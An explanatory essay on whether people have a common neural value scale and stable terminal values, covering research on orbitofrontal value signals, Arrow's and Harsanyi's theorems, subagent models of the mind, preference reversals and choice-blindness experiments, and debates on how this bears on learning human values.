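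Much of the brain activity that researchers have interpreted as an option's value may show only how well the option serves the person's current goal, and that goal can come from an experimenter's instructions. If a woman is asked to point out the ugliest mug on a screen, the activity may be highest for a mug she doesn't want.

### Choosing without a scale

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values on a common scale but doubt that it usually does. A very thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and someone who needs to get across town will take the car. Neither has to work out what an orange is worth in cars. When options are more alike, people can use shortcuts. Someone choosing between two flats might compare the rents first, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large enough,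 and otherwise compare their sizes.

Such shortcuts can mislead an experimenter looking for value signals. Hayden and Niv give the example of bees choosing a nest site. Sites differ in about twenty ways that matter, but a scout typically checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. It returns and signals to the others if the site seems good enough, and sites that attract some bees then attract more. The scouts' signals correlate with the quality of the sites, although no bee has worked out how good any site is overall.

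Their other main argument concerns learning. Some reinforcement learning methods adjust the tendency to take each action without storing an estimate of the action's worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and so always take the third action. No other policy earns more juice, but these tendencies don't show that the second action is better than the first or that the fourth is as good as the third.

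People sometimes behave as if they had learned in this way. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, because they had learned to favour it within its pair. Hayden and Niv argue that learning values cannot explain this mistake. But a person who valued each option relative to the average of its pair would make the same mistake. The result does count against a scale on which each option has a fixed position.

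Hayden and Niv see a similar weakness in the neural evidence. In an early monkey study, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, as if the comparison had already taken place. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) partly answers this objection by showing that the neurons adjust their responses to the range of values on offer. Changing the range doesn't change the monkeys' preferences, so some later step must correct for the adjustment. Hayden and Niv also suggest that neurons may be responding to the identity of a reward rather than its value. Pastor-Bernier's experiment makes that unlikely for the neurons that responded similarly to quite different mixtures.

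Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and deny that there is any universal scale. In their view, people compare things only by a "covering value", a standard that applies to the choice at hand. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates. Candidate A has an h-index of 62, meaning that 62 of A's papers have at least 62 citations each, and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown see no higher standard, such as "academic quality", for judging whether A's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs B's 3-point lead in teaching.

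Trade-offs are still possible under a single covering value. Suppose a standard step up in extraversion improves someone's teaching by 0.7, and the same step in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. Then a teacher needs 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75 steps of conscientiousness to make up for one step of extraversion. The rate may be different for a researcher, and no rate converts teaching into research. If both matter, the university can treat one as decisive or count the standards on which each candidate wins. Counting wins can produce inconsistent choices, as Arrow's theorem about voting implies.

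One objection is that some choices between very different goods are easy. Walasek and Brown discuss Jonathan Baron's example of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests that she can weigh the two dangers. Walasek and Brown reply that she could reach the same decision without weighing anything, for instance by giving priority to treating the infection.

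That explains this one choice, but it would be hard to extend to a series of them. If the risk of miscarriage rose to one in ten, she might refuse treatment for a mild infection and still accept it for a deadly one. A fixed priority or a fixed limit on the risk would not produce this pattern, because the risk she accepts depends on how bad the infection is. Similarly, most university committees would care whether the gap in h-index was 2 or 50, even if none of them could state the exchange rate. So people seem able to make rough trade-offs across covering values, though Walasek and Brown are probably right that people have no precise rate to consult.

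### A currency for learning

In a reply published in March 2026, Sripada argues that these critics have looked for the common currency only in how the brain chooses between options. The brain might also use a common scale earlier, when it learns which actions to favour.

Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets food worth 5 and a mild shock worth −2. The total of 3 makes it more likely to press again. If the shock were worth −6, the total would be −1 and the rat would become less likely to press. After enough training, the rat may have only a tendency to press or not, with no record of how good the food was or how bad the shock was. Hayden and Niv are right that such a rat compares no values when it acts, but a common currency still shaped its tendency, which came from adding the values of the food and the shock.

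Some evidence from rats supports a division of this kind. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) gave rats a version of the two-step task with ports in place of symbols. The rats chose only at the first step and sometimes got water at the second. Orbitofrontal neurons tracked the expected value of the port that might give water, which the rat was learning about, but only weakly tracked the value of the ports it had chosen between. When the researchers silenced the region, the changes in the rats' behaviour matched computer simulations of impaired learning, not impaired choosing. This may also be why Gardner's rats did so well without the region, since they already knew the pellets and had little left to learn.

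Sripada concludes that every reinforcement learning method uses a common currency. This is nearly true by definition, because the standard methods start from a single number for reward. It is less clear whether the brain has one teaching signal that adds up all goods and harms, or several that are never combined. Sripada argues that reinforcement learning explains so much of attention, memory and action that a common currency is likely, but acknowledges that other researchers explain some of the same findings without it.

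### A currency for choosing between systems

The brain could also use a common scale to compare its own methods of choosing. Sripada imagines that a person's planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a learned policy recommends B without assigning a value to either option. The two outputs can't be compared directly, but the person can still judge which method is better to follow, given how accurate each has been and how much time and effort it takes.

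Suppose that planning finds the better option 90% of the time and the policy finds it 75% of the time. Finding the better option is worth 10, and planning takes time and effort worth 2. Relying on planning is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and relying on the policy is worth 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so the person should follow the policy and take B. If finding the better option is worth 20 instead, planning is worth 16 and the policy is worth 15, so the person should take A.

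This calculation does not use the 12 or the 4. If the person already has those numbers, the effort of planning is in the past and should no longer count, so planning comes out ahead by 9 to 7.5 even at the lower stakes. The effort of planning can favour the policy only if the person picks a method before doing any planning, and so before having those numbers. Sripada allows for this possibility and two others. Both systems may produce an answer before the brain decides between them, or the brain may use the faster system's answer unless some check overrides it. Researchers do not yet know which of these happens in which situations.

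The best evidence for a scale at this level is that larger rewards make people plan more only where planning helps. If people just tried harder whenever the stakes were high, they would plan more everywhere. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths found something similar for mental shortcuts. In their model, people learn from experience how much reward each strategy brings for the time it takes, and this model explained people's choices of strategy better than simpler models did.

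This also lets Sripada account for shortcuts. Sripada concedes that a flat-hunter who looks only at rent has not compared the flats on a common scale. But she may have learned to look only at rent because doing so saved her time and led to good flats before. If so, the common scale helped her choose the shortcut, even though she didn't use that scale to choose the flat.

Sripada also explains how someone with a common scale can be inconsistent. Suppose job candidate A has a good personality and a poor work ethic, B is the reverse, and people like them equally. Adding a third candidate who closely resembles A takes many choices away from A and few from B. No fixed utility function fits this pattern, but it can arise if people's attention moves between personality and work ethic while they keep a running total for each candidate. When they think about personality, A and the newcomer share the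 gains, while B gets all the gains from work ethic. The totals are on a common scale, but the result depends on who else has applied. So even if Sripada is right, people may lack the stable utility function that many alignment writers want them to have.

### Would a common currency be a terminal value?

A scale that ranks systems by their reliability is a poor candidate for a terminal value, because a system has to be reliable at something. A patient may trust her surgeon more than her cousin for advice about her knee. Her trust helps her decide whose advice to take, but her goal is to walk. In Sripada's account, a system earns trust by picking the actions that bring the most reward, so any terminal value would have to come from whatever determines the reward.

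Sripada describes several "intrinsic aims", such as nourishment and safety, each with a weight that reflects its importance. On this view, a creature has many ends from the start, and the common currency is a way of adding them up. Evolution and experience can set the strength of a want, just as they can create the want, without giving the creature another goal. This is a possible reply to Ajantaival, who could ask what sets the weights if not some further end. Someone could still argue that the scale measures pleasantness and that pleasantness is what people are after, but Sripada deliberately leaves open how value relates to pleasure.

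### What experiment would decide?

Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. An experimenter would show a monkey two symbols that it had never seen together, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, and then a different symbol promising 0.2 ml. Neurons that encode value on a common scale should respond about equally to the pair and to the single symbol. The experimenter would then make the monkey prefer one symbol without changing the juice it promised, for example by showing it more often, and check that the neurons' responses stayed the same.

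The second part of the test seems too strict. If the monkey has come to like a symbol more, the option's subjective value may really have risen. Hayden and Niv recognise that nobody can measure an animal's values independently of its preferences. The first part is fairer, and Pastor-Bernier's group had already come close to it. More than 90% of the neural responses to new mixtures were about as strong as the curves from earlier mixtures had predicted.

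But Walasek and Brown could accept a perfect result, since two juices can both be good for the same thing, such as quenching thirst. An experiment that challenged their view would need goods that people value for quite different reasons. Suppose someone will do ten minutes of dull work for £2 and twenty minutes of it to avoid a mild shock. If the person has a common scale, avoiding the shock should be worth about £4. Researchers could ask on a different day how much the person would pay to avoid the shock, and see whether the answer matched. Walasek and Brown's view gives no particular reason to expect that it would. The researchers would have to keep people from working out the answer by arithmetic, and would need to use many goods, because a single mismatch could come from wandering attention.

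Even a clear failure would be evidence only against a common scale for comparing options, and Sripada could still say that the brain uses one in learning. One could test that with something like the rat's lever, adjusting the food and shock until they cancel out, as judged by the rat's choices elsewhere. If the brain adds them into one teaching signal, the rat should learn to treat the lever much like one that does nothing. If food and danger train separate systems, the rat should learn both to approach the lever and to fear it, and might hover a few inches away.

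## Can subsystems that disagree add up to one consistent set of goals?

Even if the brain has no common scale, its subsystems have to produce one action at a time. They could settle a disagreement by majority vote, which doesn't require a common scale, but even three voters can produce inconsistent results.

Suppose a woman has a free Friday evening and could watch television, see friends or go to the gym. Her habits favour television, then friends, then the gym. She is lonely and restless, so her emotional reactions favour friends, then the gym, then television. Her deliberative system favours the gym, then television, and puts friends last because they stay out late and she has an early train. (A habit hardly has preferences, but we can rank the options by how strongly it pulls her towards each.)

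Habit and deliberation favour television over friends, habit and emotion favour friends over the gym, and emotion and deliberation favour the gym over television. Each subsystem's own ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes this pattern, the Condorcet cycle, as the most famous illustration of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

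In *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) explain how cyclic preferences can cost a person money. Suppose the woman plans to see friends and will pay £1 to exchange any plan for one she prefers. She pays to switch to television, again to switch to the gym, and a third time to switch back to friends. She now has her original plan and £3 less, and someone could offer her the same trades again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

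She could protect herself by never returning to an option she has rejected, but then what she does that evening depends on the order in which she compares the options. If she first compares television with friends, she picks television, then drops it for the gym. If she first compares friends with the gym, she ends up watching television.

### May's experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May looked for cycles like this in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage candidates, two at a time.

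| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Option A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. The 17 students whose preferences were circular all preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as they would if they chose whichever option won on more attributes. If the cycles had been mistakes, equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all 17 going in this direction would have been about 1 in 131,000.

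May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately. That goes well beyond what this experiment showed. The choices were hypothetical, and 45 of the 62 students had no cycle in their preferences, including 21 who simply ranked the candidates by intelligence. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people can make trade-offs between attributes, and are more inclined to do so when they notice a cycle and want to escape it.

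Choosing by counting attributes can produce circular preferences even when the majorities are overwhelming. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who always picks one option over another if it is better on at least 11 of 12 attributes. With 12 options, each can beat the next by 11 to 1, and the last can beat the first by the same margin.

Cycles also don't require several subsystems. In an example adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer prefers the job candidate with the higher IQ, unless the scores are less than three points apart, in which case the employer prefers the one with more experience. Candidate A has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, B has 117 and three years, and C has 119 and none. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of their experience, but prefers C to A because their scores differ by four points. A single rule produced this cycle, so a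 cycle in someone's choices is weak evidence that the person is divided.

Some apparent preference cycles are harmless. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an investor who would rather gain $800 on shares she bought yesterday than $900 on shares she had forgotten about, because she can take pride in the purchase. She would rather gain the $900 than $1,000 on shares after selling half of them the day before, because she would regret the sale. But she would rather have the $1,000 than the $800, because the extra $200 outweighs the regret. No one can exploit this cycle to take her money, since no one can sell her the experience of having bought the right shares yesterday. Her pride and regret are part of her options, so an observer who records only the dollar amounts will misread her preferences.

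### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Majority rule is only one way to combine rankings. Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, covers all the others as well. Applied to a person with two or more subsystems and at least three options, it concerns rules that turn the subsystems' rankings into a ranking for the whole person. Four conditions seem reasonable:

1. Whatever the subsystems' rankings are, the rule produces a consistent ranking of all the options.
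2. If every subsystem prefers one option to another, so does the person.
3. The person's ranking of two options depends only on how the subsystems rank those two.
4. No subsystem always gets its way regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority rule breaks the first, and letting deliberation decide everything breaks the fourth. Giving points for first, second and third place breaks the third condition, because a new option can change the order of the old ones. Walasek and Brown infer that the lack of a common scale severely limits how rational even one person's decisions can be.

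Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* shows that voting can be ambiguous even with only two options. A voter compares candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria for each issue, such as experience and negotiating skill. Y is better in 9 of the 15 comparisons and wins on every issue by three criteria to two. But on three of the five criteria, X is better for two of the three issues, so X wins if the voter counts by criterion instead of by issue. The same thing could happen inside a person. If each subsystem has one vote, the result can depend on how we divide the mind into subsystems, and neuroscientists have not agreed on a division.

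The usual solution is to use more information than rankings. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) blames logical positivism for Arrow's third condition and for economists' reluctance to use richer information about utility. Suppose we could score how strongly each of the woman's subsystems favours each evening.

| | Television | Friends | Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Emotion | 1 | 9 | 4 |
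| Deliberation | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 17 | 14 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals put friends first, the gym second and television last, with no cycle. This works only if a point means the same in every row. If deliberation's points should count three times as much, the totals become 21, 25 and 28, and she should go to the gym. So it is not enough to know how strongly each subsystem prefers one option to another on its own scale.

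### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, adding is the only way to combine preferences. He was writing about societies, but the mathematics also applies to the parts of a person. Suppose each subsystem ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the person as a whole. Suppose also that whenever every subsystem is indifferent between two gambles, the person is too. Then the person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the subsystems' utility functions, give or take a constant:

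U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

If the person also agrees with any subsystem whose preference the others don't oppose, every weight is positive.

A case with two subsystems, emotion and deliberation, shows why their utilities are added. Each gives its best evening a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. In one gamble, a coin toss decides which subsystem gets its best evening while the other gets its worst. In another, the toss decides whether both get their best or both get their worst. Each subsystem has an even chance of its best evening in either gamble, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the person must be indifferent too. If an evening that is worst for both is worth 0 to her, then an evening that is best for both must be worth the sum of the two evenings that are best for one and worst for the other.

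But the woman might prefer the gamble in which one side of her always gets what it wants, and the theorem's conditions rule out that preference. They also require the subsystems to agree about probabilities, but a nervous passenger may feel fear as if a crash were likely while her deliberative system correctly assigns it a low probability. When subsystems differ in both their beliefs and their wants, there is in general no weighted sum that preserves everything they agree on. A habit probably has no expected utilities at all, since it does not respond to changes in what its action leads to.

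Even where the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. The woman in the example sees her friends if the weights are equal and goes to the gym if deliberation gets triple weight, and she is consistent in both cases. The weights also depend on the units in which we measure each subsystem's utility, which the theorem doesn't fix either.

### Sotala's subagents

Kaj Sotala describes how a mind might become fairly coherent without finding any weights. Sotala defines subagents as parts of the mind that may have different goals and beliefs, but says they may also be passive, like sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time.

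On this account, the mind has at least two ways of keeping its behaviour coherent. It can add new rules on top of old ones that caused trouble. For example, a child bitten by a dog in a park may come to avoid parks, and later learn an exception for parks where dogs are on leads. The mind can also reprocess the memory behind a rule, so that the rule loses its force.

Suppose a man stays silent in meetings because his classmates once laughed at an answer he gave. He has often resolved to speak up. In Sotala's view, he fails because some of his subsystems are not convinced that speaking up is a good idea, so the system as a whole keeps the old behaviour. If he recalls the classroom while vividly aware that his colleagues welcome questions, he may stop expecting humiliation, and then none of his subsystems oppose speaking up.

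Experiments, first in rats, have shown that recalling a memory can leave it open to change until the brain stores it again. The idea that this explains sudden changes in psychotherapy is more speculative.

Sotala's account works best for conflicts about facts. The man's subsystems may all want him to be respected and differ only about what will happen if he speaks. The woman with a free evening, however, could know exactly how either choice would turn out and still be torn between company and exercise.

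### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) describes a mind that can leave such conflicts unresolved without losing money. A committee choosing a pizza, for example, might have two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms. The committee changes its order only if neither member objects. It will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but it will never exchange pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse.

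The committee has incomplete preferences, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent chooser would trade pepperoni for mushroom plus a free drink. The committee would refuse as long as the pepperoni lover cared more about pepperoni than about the drink. If it had mushroom instead, it might refuse pepperoni plus a drink because the mushroom lover objected. No one can use the committee as a money pump, because every trade it accepts makes at least one member better off and neither worse off, so no series of trades can lead back to where it started.

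If the woman's three subsystems worked this way, she would keep whatever plan she already had, since at least one subsystem would object to each switch. So she would refuse all three of the £1 exchanges she accepted before. But she might spend the evening at the gym only because she had booked a class a month ago.

Wentworth thinks humans behave more like such a committee than like a single utility maximiser, partly because people's preferences seem to depend on how they reached their present situation. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Similarly, each trader in a financial market can have a utility function while the market as a whole has none, because the market's choices depend on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders.

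Wentworth also argues that a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The method is to place the options in a space with enough dimensions that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher on every dimension. Each dimension then becomes a committee member. So finding a committee that fits a person's choices does not show that the person's brain contains its members.

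### The gains from an agreement

Four years later, Wentworth changed position after an argument from Nate Soares. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with incomplete preferences can often do better by agreeing in advance to act as a single agent.

In their example, John and David share a pizza, and both like sausage best and plain cheese least. John gives pepperoni a utility of 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. David gives anchovy 3, pepperoni 2 and mushroom 1. Each vetoes any change he dislikes, so John blocks a switch from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks a switch from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

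They can do better if John sometimes allows the change from mushroom to anchovy and David sometimes allows the change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they set the odds so that each change happens on an extra 10% of evenings. On average, John loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the first change and gains 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the second. David gains 0.2 from the first and loses 0.1 from the second. They have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, and each gains 0.1 overall.

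Wentworth and Lorell argue that the committee can make such an agreement whenever it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. The preferences fit a utility function only when no such gap is left. Parts of a person might reach similar agreements. For example, someone might let deliberation decide on weekdays and feeling decide at weekends, and so stop losing whole evenings to indecision.

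The argument has gaps, several of which Wentworth and Lorell point out. John and David plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they consider each pizza. If they expect different offers, there may be no odds that both find attractive. The argument also assumes that the parts can make a binding agreement, which is a strong assumption given that people break New Year's resolutions.

Elliott Thornley objects that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one rule for acting on incomplete preferences, in which the committee looks at each exchange by itself and vetoes anything a member dislikes. Suppose the committee has mushroom, and can get pepperoni only by first accepting anchovy. If John and David plan ahead, they can accept anchovy to get pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. They don't have to decide whether anchovy is better than mushroom. So a chooser can avoid needless losses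 without having complete preferences, although agreements may still help those who can make them.

### Why separate learners can do better

Keeping subsystems separate may also have an advantage. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated creatures that had to keep several bodily needs satisfied. Some had one learner for all their needs, and others had a separate learner for each.

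An earlier paper from the group, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), describes a simple version. A creature moved around a grid with four resources in different places. Its internal level of each resource fell slightly at every step, and it had to keep all four levels near 5. The unified creature received one reward for reducing its combined distance from the four targets. The divided creature had four learners, each of which received a reward only for its own need. It added up their value estimates for each direction and usually moved in the direction with the highest total.

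For example, if the hunger learner gave north 3 and east 2, and the thirst learner gave north 0 and east 2, the creature would go east, because east's total is 4 and north's is 3. The researchers gave the two designs almost the same number of adjustable parameters, so the divided one was not larger.

The unified creature needed a long period of random movement to learn well, while the divided one did at least as well as the best unified ones with almost none. When hunger took the divided creature towards food, its thirst learner was exposed to places it would not have chosen to visit, so pursuing one need provided exploration for the others. The divided creature also coped better when, halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything it had met. It kept the other three levels steady, while the unified creature lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

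In the 2023 simulations, divided creatures also coped better than unified ones with a growing number of needs. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this partly to more efficient representation. A unified learner has to work out how every combination of needs and surroundings affects a single total, whereas each learner in a divided creature can concentrate on what matters for its own need.

These results give a reason evolution might favour a divided mind, but they don't show that such a mind lacks a common scale. The simple version added the learners' estimates together, which made sense because the researchers had given every need the same kind of reward. They also judged both designs by their total distance from all the targets. So the divided creature did better on a single standard, even though none of its parts was optimising for it.

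### Consistent choices and terminal values

Coherence arguments give people a reason to avoid preferences that would make them pay to end up where they started. They don't show that people already avoid such preferences, or that those who don't will suffer much. Someone who notices that she has paid £3 for nothing can stop trading, and Walasek and Brown find little evidence that incoherence harms people's wealth, health or happiness.

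They also reveal little about why a person wants something. Alice might pick vegetables for their taste or for her health, and someone with perfectly consistent preferences might choose the gym because she values being fit in itself or because her job requires it. Conflicting wants can also all be ends, so the woman whose preferences form a cycle might want company, exercise and rest each for its own sake.

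Coherence also doesn't determine how she should combine her subsystems' rankings. She can remove her cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. If she decides she prefers friends to television, she gets the ranking her emotions favoured. If she decides she prefers the gym to friends, she gets deliberation's ranking, and if she decides she prefers television to the gym, she gets habit's. All three rankings are consistent, so she needs some other reason to side with one subsystem over the others.

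## Are a person's values stable, or put together on the spot?

The example of the free evening assumed that each of the woman's subsystems already ranked television, friends and the gym. Many psychologists think that people often have no ranking until someone asks for one. They call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering a question or making a choice, and it depends partly on how the options are presented. If all preferences were like this, none would last long enough, or hold in enough situations, to be a terminal value in the sense alignment writers need.

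### Preferences made while choosing

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic example in 1971. They showed people pairs of bets with almost equal average winnings. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average. The other might offer a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked to value each. Of 173 students in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

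The usual explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds, while people choosing focus more on the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979, but found that reversals were at least as common when people played for real money. Reversals make it hard to infer preferences from behaviour, because the choice and the price conflict and are equally good evidence of what the person prefers.

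Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) went further and tried to use random numbers to change how much people would pay. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines, and more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness", because the answers were consistent with each other even though their starting point was arbitrary.

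Later researchers have found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random numbers had only a very weak effect on the prices people put on ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List then repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named their price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and also found a much weaker effect. A 2021 meta-analysis found a moderate average effect. So an irrelevant number probably influences what people will pay, but seldom doubles it.

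Most of these experiments changed a price or a comparison without changing people's ends. Everyone betting wanted to win money, and everyone in the noise experiment wanted less noise. But they had no settled way to trade noise against money, or the odds of a prize against its size. A 2006 study is harder to explain this way. Ariely and colleagues asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen in return for $2. When the students learned that the reading was free, about a third of the first group wanted to come, compared with fewer than a tenth of the second. The question seems to have affected whether the reading was a treat or a chore. But students who have never heard a professor read poetry have little besides the question to judge by.

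People may also come to like things because they chose them. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people liked an item more after picking it and liked the rejected one less. Some of this could be a statistical illusion. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a blue mug to a green one, but rates both 6 out of 10. She will probably choose the blue one, and will probably rate it higher next time, even if her liking for it never changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* discusses one solution, which is to have people choose without knowing what the objects are, so that the choice can't reveal an earlier preference. Researchers tried this with four-year-olds, but other flaws in the study make its results hard to interpret.

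### Defending an opinion one never gave

Moral and political opinions seem a better test than mugs, because people care about them and have often thought about them before. Researchers in Sweden have tested these opinions with a method called choice blindness, in which they secretly swap a person's choice and see whether the person notices. In the first experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and on three of 15 trials the researchers used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

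Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general principles and the rest rated current issues. When participants turned back to the first page to explain their answers, a strip of paper had come away and exposed the opposite version of two statements, with the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

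People noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals where their rating had been at either end of the scale. Those who said their moral opinions were generally strong were no more likely to notice than the others.

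This result has less dramatic explanations. A person who sees her own rating next to a statement has good reason to think she meant it, and those who did notice a change generally assumed they had misread the question. Several of the statements also involved a trade-off between two goods. A woman who cares about both privacy and preventing terrorism can argue sincerely for or against monitoring email, because each position serves something she wants. The trick would then show that she has no firm view about which should give way, even if she has cared about both all her life.

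In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tried to move people's votes near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 participants, the experimenter substituted a set of answers that favoured the other side, changing 6.8 answers on average. These participants corrected only 22% of the changed answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a final score that put them in the opposite camp. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false score. In a comparison group with unaltered answers, the shift was 1.7 millimetres.

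Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the participants were willing to consider changing sides, compared with about 10% of voters in opinion polls. That figure is generous because it includes 12% who were undecided throughout and 6% who began undecided and then decided. The trick caused 29% to abandon a definite intention, of whom about a third switched sides and the rest became undecided. That is still a lot of people, though the researchers measured the change in the same session. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports a similar US experiment, says only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates "at least momentarily".

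The result did not carry over to Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried the trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires just before the 2015 presidential election. Participants missed 60% of the altered answers, but nobody who already had a candidate switched to the other one. Some said they felt too strongly against the other party, and others said the questions didn't cover what they believed. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their intended vote, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they did not ask to change them.

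The Argentine results suggest that a person can be easily fooled about an answer even when what it was supposed to express is hard to change. They don't show that what stayed stable was a value, because a vote can express loyalty to a party more than any view about policy. In Sweden, about half of the people who resisted the false score gave their ideological identity or their past votes as the reason.

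### The case against fixed values

Alexey Turchin thinks findings like these should make AI researchers doubt that human values exist. In Turchin's view, values are a useful way to describe people, but nothing in the brain makes one description the right one, just as a mountain with three summits can be described as one mountain or three. If so, a person has no "true" values for a machine to learn, and different methods of looking for them may give different answers.

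Turchin's main evidence is that the values people profess predict their behaviour poorly. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk came across a man slumped in their path. Of those with plenty of time, 63% helped him, but only about 10% of those in a hurry did. Turchin also cites the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett, who estimate that the correlation between a person's traits or past behaviour and what the person does in a single new situation is about 0.3 at best.

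These results show how much situations matter, but they are weaker evidence about what people want. A student who hurries past may care about both the sick man and the people waiting to hear the talk. A correlation of 0.3 between single occasions is also compatible with quite stable differences between people, as the psychologist Seymour Epstein pointed out in 1979. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.3, a person's average over ten occasions should correlate with their average over ten others at (10 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81.

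Stuart Armstrong, who works on how machines might learn human preferences, makes a more careful claim in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*. The essay opens with a survey of Americans from around 1950. When interviewers began by asking whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% said yes. When they began by asking whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, 90% said yes, and 73% then said yes to the communist journalists. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the questions in 1980 and found the same effect, but smaller.

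Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer showed these people's real values. Most of them probably had some attachment to press freedom and some to their country, and the first question brought one or the other to mind. *Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018) calls such values underdefined, because people have no strong opinion and their answer depends on the wording. Values are contradictory when firm opinions conflict, as when someone loves food and badly wants to be thin. They are changeable when they shift with new information or social pressure, for example, and manipulable when someone else can push them in a chosen direction. Manipulation worries Armstrong most. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) raises the possibility that a ten-minute chat with a clever enough persuader might amount to brainwashing.

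Only some of this counts against terminal values. Two firm values can conflict even if both are ends. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that it is reasonable for someone to put weight ahead of food after overeating has caused health problems. That person may only have learned something about the consequences of eating. Learning about consequences doesn't explain changes caused by social pressure, which Armstrong's definition also covers. But Armstrong presumes that people shift little on the values they consider core, and change most easily on the issues they have thought about least.

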